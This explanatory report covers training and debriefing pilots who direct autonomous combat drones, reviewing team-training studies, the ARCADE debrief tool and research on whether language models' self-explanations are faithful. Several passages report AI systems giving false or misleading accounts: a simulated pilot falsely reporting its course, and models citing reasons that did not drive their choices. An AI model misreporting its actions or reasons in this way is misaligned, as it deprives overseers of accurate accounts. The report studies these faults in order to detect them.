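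Commanders also need to know whether crews have learned this. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that the Army still assesses the readiness of Patriot units only by equipment maintenance and replacement. If the Air Force did the same, a CCA squadron with working aircraft could report itself ready for combat even if none of its pilots knew when to doubt them.

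## What crews are taught and which training methods work

Knowing when to doubt a CCA is one part of what a pilot has to learn. The National Academies' *Training Human-AI Teams* (2022) lists four things that people in human-AI teams have to understand: their role, the machine, how to interact with it, and how to interact with the other people. On the "screen north" search, the pilot's role includes deciding what to do about the contacts that the CCAs report. She also has to know that their cameras are error-prone in haze, how to word an order so that the software can interpret it only one way, and what to tell the pilot who takes over from her.

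The committee expected that teaching all four without overwhelming people would be hard. It found plenty of material for training human teams but none explicitly devoted to teams with AI, so a course for CCA crews has to start largely from what human crews learn.

### Skills, knowledge and traits

Two papers from a military training and simulation conference break the content down further. One, by Rebensky and colleagues, starts with what people need in any team with a machine, such as an understanding of its capabilities and confidence in managing it. It then adds other skills as the machine takes on more tasks or riskier ones, and as the team becomes more complex or more spread out.

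One of these skills is performance monitoring, which means judging a teammate's work accurately and acting on the result. Crews also have to check at the right frequency. A pilot who checks a CCA every ten seconds neglects her own aircraft, but if she checks only every ten minutes, it may search the wrong sector for nine minutes before she notices.

Crews could also be taught perspective taking, which means trying to see a situation as a teammate does. Instructors already teach it to people who will work with colleagues from other cultures, and Rebensky and colleagues see a parallel because a person and a machine also start from different assumptions. A CCA pilot would ask what data the software has received, since asking what a human wingman would have understood will often give her the wrong answer.

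*Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020), the second paper, is by US Navy training researchers and sorts the content by the kind of learning involved. Suppose a CCA reports that it has lost a contact. The pilot can follow a rule and ask for the contact's last known position. If she understands the system, she also knows that a radar can lose an aircraft that turns across its beam. By troubleshooting, she can work out whether that has happened or an enemy is jamming the radar. With practice, she may recognise jamming from the pattern on her display without having to reason about it. An instructor can teach the rule in a minute, but the pilot needs many examples to learn to recognise the pattern.

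Anania and colleagues also point to two long-standing problems with automated cockpits. Operators have had incomplete or wrong beliefs about what the equipment could do, and have been unable to apply classroom learning in the aircraft. A lecture on a CCA's error boundary may therefore do little good unless pilots also experience it in a simulator.

Both lists draw heavily on research about human teams, so many of their entries are reasonable guesses about what will help people who work with machines. Some entries are also hard to teach. Rebensky and colleagues include openness to experience and a preference for teamwork, which are closer to personality than to skill, so a squadron that wanted them would probably do better to select people who already have them. The question of what to teach was still open in 2026. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (March 2026) investigates whether people can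 efficiently learn the teamwork skills needed to work with AI agents. A review by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues, *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* (August 2026), separates team skills such as communication and coordination from self-regulation, which includes calibrating trust. A pilot could communicate well but calibrate trust badly, for example by sending a CCA everything it needs and then believing whatever it reports.

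### The controls and the partner

Jensen would like the part of the course on the tablets and interface to become unnecessary. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript of the February panel, someone had recently asked his unit whether it needed a guidebook and a training syllabus for them. The unit replied that nobody has a manual for a smartphone, and that the tablet should be as easy to use.

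That is a sensible aim for a tablet. A pilot who has to search for a menu during a fight isn't looking at the enemy, and learning menus takes training time away from tactics. But his remark was only about the controls, and a pilot who has mastered those may still know little about how the CCA will behave. She might learn in an afternoon to order "screen north" and still not know what it does when two contacts appear at once.

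Instructors can test the two kinds of knowledge separately. To test knowledge of the controls, they can time how long a pilot takes to send the right order and count the wrong presses. To test knowledge of the CCA, they can freeze the simulator and ask the pilot what the CCA will do next. If the Air Force achieves Jensen's aim, almost every pilot will do well on the controls test, so a squadron that used only that test would not learn whether its pilots understood the aircraft.

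Simple controls might make the problem worse by leading people to think the machine behind them is simple or reliable. People already expect a lot. The National Academies committee cites research in which people often wanted autonomous teammates to be as good as human ones or better. Asiala and McCarthy (2025), in *Team Training in the Age of AI*, describe the same research as showing that people often expect flawless performance and seamless communication. They conclude that a key part of training is teaching people what their machine partners can and can't do.

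How much a pilot needs to know about a CCA also depends on how closely the two work together. Asiala and McCarthy use an older classification of teams, based on how work passes between members. At one end, members work separately and their results are added together, as when a CCA and a pilot each search half of the sky. In the middle, one member finishes a job and passes it to the next, as when the CCA finds a target and the pilot attacks it. At the far end, the members adjust to one another throughout, as when the CCA and pilot attack together from different directions. A new squadron could therefore start with separate searches and leave joint attacks until its pilots can predict how the CCA will behave.

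### Procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training

Team training generally works, at least for all-human teams. Delise and colleagues (2010) combined the results of 21 studies and found that trained teams were more effective. Researchers have studied three training methods in particular.

In procedural training, a team practises a procedure until it becomes routine. A crew might rehearse what each pilot does when a datalink fails until nobody needs a prompt. The National Academies committee notes that teams often train this way where the workload is high and departing from the standard procedure could be disastrous.

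In cross-training, each crew member learns the others' duties. A drone crew's photographer might spend a session as the navigator and see how much the navigator has to look up before answering a question about height. The photographer may then ask such questions earlier.

In perturbation training, an instructor disrupts the task during practice so that the team has to coordinate in a new way. For example, the instructor might cut the message line between navigator and pilot without warning, so that they have to discover that the photographer can still reach both of them. Instructors do this because a team that has had to reorganise itself several times should do so faster when it meets a problem that no instructor anticipated.

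Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen's *Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared the three methods using 26 all-human teams, each trained by one method. The teams flew nine simulated drone missions, including three critical tests in which they had to adapt to new situations.

Teams trained with disruptions did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in the third and gained the most shared knowledge about teamwork. Procedural training produced the least adaptable teams. In ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, Cooke called the result somewhat surprising because cross-training is so common that many people assume it is the best way to make teams adaptable.

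The experiment supports Cooke's view that how a team interacts matters more than how much knowledge its members share, since the teams that learned most about each other's work weren't usually the ones that coped best. However, only eight or nine teams trained with each method, and three test missions cover few of the surprises a crew might meet. The result is also only weak evidence against procedural training for its usual purpose. According to Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah's *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* (2017), that method leads to high performance on the practised task but doesn't carry over well to different ones. In an emergency drill, high performance on the practised task is what a crew wants.

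The ranking might be different if one team member were a machine. When an instructor cuts a message line, three people can quickly agree on another route, but a CCA can follow them only if its software accepts the same message from a different sender. The crew might therefore find a solution that its software does not support. The exercise would still be useful, because the crew would learn which solutions work with the CCA and the engineers would learn which ones to add.

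### When the robot learns too

Stefanos Nikolaidis, Julie Shah and colleagues adapted cross-training to human-robot pairs. The partners swap jobs so that both can learn.

The robot's program keeps two sets of numbers. The first estimates *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that situation *s* will turn into situation *s*′ if the robot takes action *a*. Because the result also depends on what the person does meanwhile, this estimate is in effect a prediction of the person's behaviour. The second, the reward *R*, scores how desirable each outcome is, and the robot chooses actions whose expected scores are high.

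Suppose a person places three screws in a board and a robot drills them in. In these roles, the robot counts what the person does. If she starts with the left-hand screw eight times out of ten, the program sets the probability of that choice at about 0.8, and the robot can move to the left in advance. They then swap roles, and the person waits until all three screws are in place before she starts drilling. The program takes this as how she wants the drilling done and raises the reward for waiting. When they swap back, the robot waits too. She has also learned what it is like to drill for a partner that places screws in no particular order, so she may place them more predictably.

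*Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 study by Nikolaidis, Shah and two colleagues as evidence that cross-training benefits human-robot pairs. Cross-training is attractive because the person doesn't have to put her preferences into words or mark each of the robot's actions as good or bad.

Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah did the same for perturbation training. They wanted a learning program that would help teams of humans and robots with different abilities perform well on tasks they hadn't practised. Their robot keeps what it learned from each version of a task and draws on all of it when a new version appears. It could easily fail on new versions if it overwrote its earlier learning each time the task changed.

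This kind of learning may not suit a CCA. The screw-driving robot adjusts to one person, but a CCA may work with dozens in a day. If it learned to wait because its first pilot preferred that, it might confuse the second. Commanders would also have to approve an aircraft whose behaviour changed with each training session. Engineers could still use recordings of pilots playing the CCA's role to improve the software for everybody.

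The human half of cross-training is easier to adopt. An instructor could put a pilot in the CCA's place in a simulator, with only its sensor data, its stored plan and the order "screen north". She would soon discover how little information the order contains. But she might also conclude that the software reasons as she did, which would be worse than knowing nothing about it. After each run, the instructor should show her what the real mission autonomy did with the same data and ask her to explain the difference.

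### Thirty teams and a pretend machine

Few studies have directly tested training with a machine partner. In one of the more thorough ones, Johnson and colleagues used the Arizona drone simulator to compare two kinds of training with an ordinary introduction. Sixty people aged 18 to 33, from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, formed 30 pairs, each with a navigator and a photographer. The researchers told each pair that the third team member, the pilot, was a computer program, but the pilot was actually a member of the research staff following a script in another room.

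The researchers had first compared the three most effective and three least effective teams from an earlier experiment. They concluded that a team overcame an equipment fault by quickly sharing information between workstations, but that when the autonomous pilot made an error, its partners had to persist with it until it did the right thing. One kind of training aimed at faster sharing, and the other at persistence and realistic expectations. Each of the three groups had ten teams, and everyone had half an hour of slides and one 40-minute practice mission.

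| | Ordinary introduction | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | Controls, roles and the steps for taking a photograph | Also covered who has which information, and encouraged people to pass it on | Also warned that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and required persistence |
| Pilot in the practice mission | Waited 60 seconds before prompting for missing information or sending its own | Waited 20 seconds | Waited 60 seconds, and also responded late to a message. A researcher suggested a malfunction and told the team to send it again |

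The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, each with 11 to 13 targets. The pilot returned to its normal 60-second delay for every team, so any effect of the coordination training had to come from what people had learned in training. The first mission went normally, and each of the other four contained two failures.

Three of the failures were errors by the pilot. It kept asking for information that its partners had already sent, it flew at the wrong height and speed for a target, and in the last mission it headed for an enemy site while reporting a different destination. Four were equipment failures. The photographer lost the flight data, the pilot lost the flight data, messages from the photographer stopped reaching the pilot, and all the screens went dark one after another. An eighth failure combined both kinds, and the researchers excluded it from their analysis. Teams had between five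 and a half and ten minutes to overcome each failure and take a good photograph.

Johnson and colleagues found that teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than teams with the ordinary introduction, but were no better than the others at overcoming equipment failures. Calibration training had no clear effect on either kind of failure. The researchers had predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with the pilot's failures.

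The coordination group also communicated better in general. Relative to how often they asked for something, its members sent information or suggestions more often than members of either other group. They also handled targets more efficiently than the group with the ordinary introduction, though not clearly more efficiently than the calibration group.

The researchers have a plausible explanation for the surprise. When equipment failed, teams had to do something new, such as sending a message through a teammate or asking for data from someone who didn't normally supply it. Coordination training had taught them to carry out the normal exchange sooner, which didn't help when that exchange was impossible. But to overcome most of the pilot's failures, they mainly had to promptly resend the right information until it worked. Perturbation training prepared the all-human teams of 2010 for disruptions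 much like these equipment failures, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that future research combine it with their own two methods.

They attribute the improvement to entrainment, the spread of one member's habits through a team. The design can't quite establish that, because the coordination group also saw slides encouraging its members to share information, and the slides alone may have produced some of the improvement. A fourth group with the slides but a slow pilot would have separated the two effects. The distinction hardly matters to an instructor, because both methods are easy to use, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know whether a machine's behaviour can change a crew's without anyone mentioning it.

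After the first and last missions, people rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot". The calibration group's ratings ended higher than those of the other groups, but they had stayed about the same since the first mission. Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill did not differ significantly.

Trust that stays steady isn't necessarily calibrated. By the last rating, the pilot had misunderstood messages, flown at the wrong height and given false reports of its course, so people whose trust fell may have been responding sensibly. The warning may have brought the calibration group's expectations closer to the truth from the start, so that its members learned nothing new from the failures. But it may also have led them to excuse whatever the pilot did. Telling these explanations apart would require seeing whether people relied on the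 pilot when it was right and not when it was wrong. The task didn't allow that, because only the pilot could steer the drone and its partners could only keep working with it or give up. CCA pilots often have other choices, such as sending a second aircraft or looking for themselves, so calibrated trust could be much more useful to them.

All these findings come from just ten teams in each group. Each team faced three pilot failures, so each group had only 30 chances to overcome one, and the advantage could have disappeared if a few outcomes had been different. The efficiency comparison used about a thousand target scores, but these came from the same 30 teams. Scores from one team tend to be alike, so the difference is less certain than it would be with a thousand independent scores. The researchers warn that they may have missed some effects.

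The participants were also new to the work. Military aircrews have spent years learning to offer information before anyone asks for it, so a 40-minute lesson in doing so might add little. It might add more if pilots drop the habit when they believe their partner is a machine.

The staff member playing the machine could make the same mistake at the same point for all 30 teams, an advantage over a real program, which would not do so reliably. But a script contains only the failures its writers thought of, not technical faults like those of the real synthetic pilot. The pretend pilot also never learned or changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people react to a limited, polite and sometimes faulty partner than about how they would cope with any particular machine.

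Even so, it gives some reason to doubt the National Academies committee's advice that training should concentrate on taskwork until machines understand basic ideas about teamwork. The pretend pilot had very limited language and no grasp of teamwork beyond its script, yet its partners worked better with it after a short lesson in communication, so people can learn teamwork skills that make up for some of what a machine lacks.

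### Guided practice

All of Johnson's teams had to work with the pilot, because nobody else could fly. A fighter pilot, however, can do a job herself, and she may do so simply because she isn't used to asking a CCA. Wu and colleagues studied this choice in a virtual-reality game about running a transport network. The player has to connect new stations as they appear, before too many passengers are left waiting. She can build lines, add stations and move trains by hand, or ask a software agent aloud to do it.

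Eight volunteers had the same instructions and tutorial. Four then practised as they liked, while the other four had guided practice, which educational researchers call scaffolding. In the first guided session, an experimenter told the volunteers when to ask the agent for particular actions. In the second, they had to use the agent for an action of their choice every 30 seconds. All eight then played four test sessions without guidance.

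All four people from the guided group went on using the agent, on average once for every 12 actions of their own. Only one of the other four used it at all. Five more volunteers later had the guided practice, and all of them used the agent. But the guided players didn't deliver more passengers. Wu and colleagues suggest that practising alone may teach people more about the game itself, and with four people in a group, one experienced player could have hidden a real difference.

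In a further study from the same group, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) again found that guided practice led to much more teamwork with the agent, and this time the guided players also tended to score higher. Using the agent made the most difference in the periods of the game with the highest stakes. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they looked back through the data, so it needs a new test. If it holds for CCAs, a course should have pilots practise giving orders when they are busiest, because that is when they are most likely to fall back on doing everything themselves.

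A much larger experiment suggests limiting the compulsory part to practice sessions. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* describes a trial with 388 employees of a large American retailer, who all had the same AI tool for producing documents. Some worked in pairs under a protocol that required them to use the tool jointly. They produced far fewer documents than people who used it as they pleased, and the documents were worse. Others had training that presented the AI as a partner in thinking, and the best of their individual documents were better. Writing office documents has little in common with air combat, and the poor results under the protocol may have come from making people work in pairs. But requiring a pilot to give a CCA an order every 30 seconds would plainly be a bad rule in combat, even if it was useful in her first week of training.

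Asiala and McCarthy also ask, but don't answer, whether a practice agent should be more or less helpful at the beginning of a course. A simulated CCA that never errs lets a beginner concentrate on her orders, but she may rely on it too much. One that errs from the first day may put her off using it, and she will find it hard to tell its mistakes from her own. An instructor could start with a few sessions in which the CCA works properly, until she can give orders without thinking about the tablet, and then introduce failures before she has a long run of successes. Johnson's calibration group saw the pilot falter in its first mission and didn't lose trust in it later, so an early failure need not do lasting harm if someone explains it.

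### Choosing a method for each skill

No single method suits everything that a CCA pilot has to learn. The following plan is an invented example.

| What the pilot learns | Method | Exercise | What the instructor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet | Guided practice | Order, change and cancel each play while flying | Time taken and wrong presses |
| Fixed drills, such as loss of datalink | Procedural training | Repeat the drill from many starting positions | Whether each pilot does her part without a prompt |
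| What the CCA can work out from an order | Cross-training | Take the CCA's place with only its data and the order | Whether she can predict what the software will do |
| Sending information in time | Practice with a CCA that reports and asks early | Search with two pilots and a change of control | How much the pilots send before anyone asks |
| Coping when the usual way fails | Perturbation training | Lose one pilot's link to the CCA but not the other's | Whether the crew finds another way that the CCA can follow |

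The evidence for these rows is uneven. Sending information in time has the most direct support, from Johnson's teams. The evidence for perturbation training comes mainly from human crews, and nobody has shown that a pilot who plays the part of a CCA becomes better at directing one. The Air Force could test each exercise fairly cheaply by giving it to half of its first CCA pilots and comparing them with the other half on the same simulated missions. These tests would use the real software and real pilots, which the laboratory studies lacked.

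The National Academies committee wants teams to practise with AI that is sometimes wrong as well as AI that is right, so they can keep working when it fails. It also points out that these teams have no standard size or mix. A pilot who has trained only with one CCA may struggle with four, because she then has to decide which to watch.

The first instructors will probably come from the Experimental Operations Unit, whose pilots have worked with the prototypes. Rebensky and colleagues recommend involving people in a machine's development, which an ordinary squadron can't do, but they also suggest that a trusted colleague can vouch for the machine. A fighter pilot may believe another fighter pilot more readily than a manufacturer, but a colleague can just as easily pass on too much trust. An instructor who describes three times a CCA failed will probably teach students more than one who assures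 them that it works.

The committee also asks when a team should practise one standard procedure and when it should practise several variations. For CCAs, the working agreement can largely settle this. Everyone should learn the same version of the drills that people rely on when they haven't worked together before. Crews can practise different ways of doing other tasks, such as dividing up a search.

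The two kinds of practice can interfere with each other. In the last exercise in the table, the pilot who still has a link might start giving the CCA orders on her colleague's behalf. That is a good solution if control has properly passed to her, but otherwise the crew has learned to break the rule that one identifiable person is in charge. The instructor should therefore say before the exercise which rules the crew must not break, and stop the simulation if anyone breaks them.

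## Debriefing an autonomous system after a mission

After a real flight, nobody knows for certain what went wrong, so the crew has to work it out in the debrief. An instructor who stops a simulator usually knows what has just gone wrong, because she set the problem.

### How a fighter crew finds a root cause

According to Roth and Gogalniceanu's *The Fighter Pilot Debrief* (2026), pilots spend about an hour after landing on paperwork and preparation, and choose a focus for the debrief, such as why an attack failed. They may then spend half an hour reviewing a one-minute fight, four to six seconds at a time. Debriefing eight to ten fights can take five hours.

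The crew first asks whether it carried out the plan. If it did and the mission still failed, the plan was bad. If it didn't, the crew looks for the error that caused the departure from the plan. Roth and Gogalniceanu sort these errors into the same three types as Jensen: perception, decision and execution.

Debriefers need to ask "why" repeatedly because an earlier mistake often caused the visible one. Suppose a wingman runs out of missiles before the last enemy arrives. Asking why reveals that he fired two at an aircraft his leader had already hit. He did so because he never heard the leader announce the hit, and he didn't hear it because he had missed a change of radio frequency five minutes earlier. His error was one of perception, though it looked like a poor decision, so a lecture on saving missiles wouldn't have helped him.

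In *The Art of the Debrief, Part 2*, Eaves, who commanded a bomber wing, gives the usual rule for when to stop looking for causes. The root cause is normally the earliest contributing factor, because the later ones often wouldn't have occurred without it. Eaves also tells crews to compare what a speaker thought he said with what the listener thought he heard.

How an instructor asks the questions seems to matter. In *Improving pilots' tactical decisions in air combat training*, instructors learned a structured method for reviewing decision points. The pilots they debriefed understood the situation better and performed better overall than a control group.

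### Why the method fails with software

A human wingman can answer each "why" in a sentence. If he misremembers, the others can check his answer against the recordings and ask again. A CCA leaves only records, and in early demonstrations of mission autonomy, software engineers examined the code and the results. Jensen told the February panel that a pilot debrief couldn't have "the dude in the corner" searching through code. If an engineer needed ten minutes for each answer, 30 questions would take five hours. The code also shows what the software could do in any situation, but the crew wants to know what it did at a particular moment and what information it used.

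Colonel Helfrich treats the debrief equipment as part of the weapon he has to deliver. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript, his team members are using a mission autonomy laboratory to learn which commands and decision logic they can extract for the crew.

Mike Benitez of Shield AI, a former F-15E weapons officer, described one possible arrangement in *CCA and Pilots*, a Mitchell Institute podcast recorded shortly before the first CCA flew. His company divides debriefing into three levels. Engineers have full logs, pilots have a simpler tool, and between them is an experimental tool for reconstructing what information each CCA had, when it received it and what it did as a result. This tool can show, for example, whether the third aircraft in a formation received a message from the first, or when the software moved to another branch of its behaviour tree, a branching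 set of rules for choosing the next action. Benitez expected that at first a company representative would sit in the debrief and answer questions for the CCA, like an interpreter.

### ARCADE

The Air Force wants software to interpret the flight data. In early July 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, delivered a prototype called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine) to the Experimental Operations Unit for testing. ARCADE takes in pre-mission information and flight data, and pilots then question it in ordinary language. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, said the aim is to let pilots query the data as if the CCA's pilot "was sitting in the debrief room".

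Groll also said that pilots could find the same answers by studying the raw data closely, so ARCADE mainly saves time. Crews could in principle check its answers against that data, but they would lose the time saved if they checked every answer by hand.

Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledged that ARCADE can have the same problems as public language models, including hallucinations, or invented statements that sound true. Commercial models also don't know fighter pilots' vocabulary. Heier said the team had made progress on these problems, but the laboratory's announcement gives no error rate.

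Crews could also lose some skill when answers come faster. Heather Penney, who hosted the podcast, worried that instructors who receive a finished reconstruction will lose the ability to build one. Benitez recalled that when F-15E crews changed from tape to digital recording, debriefs became more efficient even though four aircraft produced 32 screens of data, because crews could go straight to the right screen at the right moment. Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, wanted evidence to settle the matter. Penney's worry applies more strongly to ARCADE than to better recordings, since a pilot who has never reconstructed a fight will struggle to notice errors in a written account of one.

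### The SMMAAL project

ARCADE uses an algorithm from an earlier Lincoln Laboratory project, SMMAAL (Shared Mental Model Alignment via After-Action Explanations). Hosea Siu and Rohan Paleja began it after talking to a unit that flies MQ-9 Reaper drones and learning how much its crews rely on debriefs.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a review tool for a task in the video game Minecraft, in which a person and a software agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. Afterwards, the person opens a web page with synchronised videos from both points of view and a timeline that marks the agent's decisions. The person can also question GPT-4, a language model, in a chat window. With each question, the model receives a file describing the mission and the agent, a log of events, and the time at which the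 person has paused the video, but not the video itself.

Suppose the agent kept chopping wood when its human partner already had enough for the whole house. The partner can ask which phase of its plan the agent was in, and learn that the agent changes phase only when the house reaches a set stage of completion. Next time, the partner can build faster at the start or collect something else.

This works well for one of the two agents, which follows a decision tree, because the program records the phase, the active branches and the chosen node at every event. The log therefore contains the actual cause of each action, and GPT-4 only has to put it into words. The other agent is driven by a language model, and the researchers save its actions and its conversation with the player, which may not include the reason for a choice. The quality of the explanation therefore depends heavily on how the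 engineers built the agent, which ARCADE's developers may not control.

The paper reports no results from human participants. Gu and colleagues planned a study in which participants would play three rounds, either with or without access to the tool after each round. The researchers would introduce random faults into the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether participants could tell why it had behaved oddly. This would be a very good test for ARCADE too.

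*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) summarises the closest results, which come from an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and others. Novices played better when the agent reported its status, but not when they could see its whole decision tree. Experts played worse with explanations. The explanations appeared during the game, so some of the harm may have come from distraction, which matters less after landing. But participants rated the explaining agents more highly whether or not those agents had helped. The test pilots at Nellis may also enjoy using ARCADE without learning the right lessons from it, so their approval can't replace a measure of its accuracy.

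### When a good explanation gives the wrong cause

Language models can write fluent explanations of almost anything, but an explanation is faithful only if it gives the factors that produced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by adding a factor to the situation. A faithful explanation should mention that factor if and only if adding it changed the decision. If ARCADE reports that a CCA turned back to save fuel, but the CCA would have turned back even with full tanks, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

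Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far models' explanations of their own answers help an observer predict what they will do next. The observer was another language model. It saw an answer, for example that a patient probably had heart disease, and predicted the answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

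(*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without),

or the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who rises from 70% to 79% scores 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained some information, but even the best model's explanations left about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run straight into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

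For the commercial models, the misleading share was about 6% to 9%. If 7% of ARCADE's explanations were misleading, a debrief with 30 questions would include about two of them, and their wording would not show which ones they were. ARCADE's actual share could be higher or lower, because choosing between two answers about a patient is very different from explaining a flight.

One finding was that models explained their own behaviour better than other models could, even stronger ones, which suggests they have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. This is particularly awkward for ARCADE, which is always an outsider because it and the mission autonomy are separate programs. It can compensate only with good records of what happened inside the CCA.

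Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much better at identifying which changes to a text would alter their own answers, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear improvement with size among the commercial models. Researchers also dispute the tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. This variation is a good reason both to repeat a test and not to accept a single explanation from ARCADE.

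### Checking an explanation

The easiest check is to require evidence from the log for every statement. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, break an agent's goal into separate requirements. At each step, their system records whether the agent acted as though it had met a requirement, and whether the agent's notes or outside information supported that. Each "yes" must cite a log entry. Both human and automated judges found the resulting accounts more faithful and complete than those from a model simply asked to explain the log.

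This catches invented reasons but not false data. If a CCA estimates that an enemy is 25 miles away and acts on that estimate, its behaviour will match its records even if the enemy was really 35 miles away. A log also contains many true entries that had nothing to do with the decision, so the decisive one is hard to pick out. *AgentHallu* tests language models on the debriefer's task of finding the earliest decisive cause of an agent's mistake. Vineis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading models were still unreliable at diagnosing failures from logs.

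Engineers can also rerun the decision by loading the version of the software that flew and feeding it the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the log is missing something that mattered, such as the exact timing of a message, and any explanation drawn from the log is suspect. If the software has a random element, they need many reruns to compare how often each choice occurs.

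An altered-scenario test goes further by changing one input and running the software again. If the turn disappears when engineers correct the distance to the enemy, the wrong distance contributed to it. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues have automated this in a system called AXIS. A language model queries a simulator with commands such as "whatif" and "remove", then builds its explanation from the results. Because the explanation rests on experiments, it is less likely to be plausible but wrong. The altered situation has to make sense, however. If engineers move an enemy ten miles away, they must also weaken its radar signal, or the software may react to the contradiction.

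Some driving models write out their reasoning before they act, and a CCA might one day do the same. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets the strict standard that if someone changes the written reasoning, the action should change to match. If the car brakes regardless of what the text contains, the written reasoning did not determine the braking.

### A CCA that turned away too early

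In this invented example, a pilot sends a CCA towards a group of enemy fighters to hold their attention while crewed jets approach from the side. The CCA is supposed to turn away 25 miles from the enemy, but it turns at 35 miles. The enemy fighters notice the crewed jets, and the attack fails.

The crew should first ask whether the turn was a mistake. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that operators should judge an autonomous system's surprises on their merits, because it may have found a good solution that they hadn't considered. But on the autonomy software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, when it only had to hold an altitude and speed inside an area on the map, it made an inappropriate turn, and he had to order it onto a heading planned in advance. In the example, a missile already on its way to the CCA could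 have justified the turn, but we will assume there was none.

Next, the crew should find out which layer of software began the turn. If the mission autonomy had ordered the aircraft straight on and the flight autonomy turned it anyway, this was an error of execution. Suppose the log shows that the mission autonomy ordered the turn. Three explanations remain:

- The CCA's sensors put the enemy ten miles too close.
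- An enemy radar was tracking the CCA, and its software ranked escaping from the radar above carrying out the order. The designers had meant it to accept that risk until 25 miles.
- The pilot chose a setting marked "short" on her tablet. She meant a short distance from the enemy, but the software took it to mean a short run and stored a turn at 35 miles.

| | Sensor error | Badly ranked priority | Unclear order |
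|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the CCA had estimated | 25 miles | 35 miles | 35 miles |
| Turning distance it had stored | 25 miles | 25 miles | 35 miles |
| Reason its software scored highest | Reached the turning distance | Escape the radar | Reached the turning distance |
| Rerun with the true distance | Flies on to 25 miles | Turns at 35 miles | Turns at 35 miles |
| Rerun with the order ranked above escape | Turns at 35 miles | Flies on to 25 miles | Turns at 35 miles |
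| Rerun with a stored distance of 25 miles | Turns at 35 miles | Turns at 35 miles | Flies on to 25 miles |

Suppose the pilot asks why the CCA turned, and ARCADE replies that it had reached its turning distance. If the cause was the ranking, the reply is false, and she can show this by comparing the first two numbers in the log. If the cause was the sensors or the order, the reply is true, but she still can't tell which of the two it was. She has to keep asking, as she would with a human wingman, what distance it had estimated, what distance it had stored, and where each number came from.

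Some of the answers aren't in the CCA's log. The crew needs the enemy's true position to show that the estimate was wrong. After a training flight, they can get it from the recordings of the aircraft that played the enemy, but after combat they may have only another jet's radar to compare. Only the pilot can say what she meant by "short". Eaves's advice about what one person said and another heard applies here too, with the stored order in place of the listener's memory.

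More than one explanation can also be true. Suppose the CCA ranked escape too high and the radar warning was false. Correcting either fault would have kept the aircraft on course. The crew should record both before anyone decides whether to change the software, the tactics or the training. The usual rule would name only the false warning as the root cause, because it came first, but a CCA with the same ranking will turn away just as early when a real radar tracks it.

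## Correcting performance by changing software or by changing tactics

Suppose the crew finds in the debrief that the CCA turned early because its software ranked escaping from the enemy's radar above carrying out the order. To keep the early turn from spoiling the next attack, engineers could change the ranking. This would be a software correction, a change to an autonomous system's code, settings or trained model that alters its behaviour. Or the pilots could accept that the CCA turns at 35 miles and change their tactics, for example by starting the crewed jets' run earlier so that they are in position before the CCA turns.

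### The two remedies step by step

| | Software correction | Change of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Engineers at the firm that wrote the mission autonomy | Weapons instructors and test squadrons, or one crew for itself |
| How long it takes | Perhaps hours to write, but often weeks to find the cause and test the change | Minutes for one crew, months for the whole force |
| How people test it | Reruns of the failed mission, many simulated missions, then flights | Practice fights in simulators and in the air |
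| How it spreads | Engineers load a copy into each aircraft | Instructors teach each pilot |
| How long it lasts | Until a later version undoes it | Until pilots forget it |
| Whether crews can see it | Only if someone tells them or they notice the new behaviour | Yes, because they carry it out |

One crew can agree at its next briefing to start the run earlier, but teaching the change to every other crew takes longer. If instructors reach one squadron a week, the twelfth will still be using the old method almost three months later, and pilots from different squadrons may fly together using different rules. By contrast, engineers could load a software correction into 150 CCAs in a night.

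But teaching a new tactic one squadron at a time also exposes its flaws before every crew adopts it. If the earlier run makes the jets easier to see, the first squadron will find out and warn the rest. A software correction reaches every copy at once, along with any new fault it contains.

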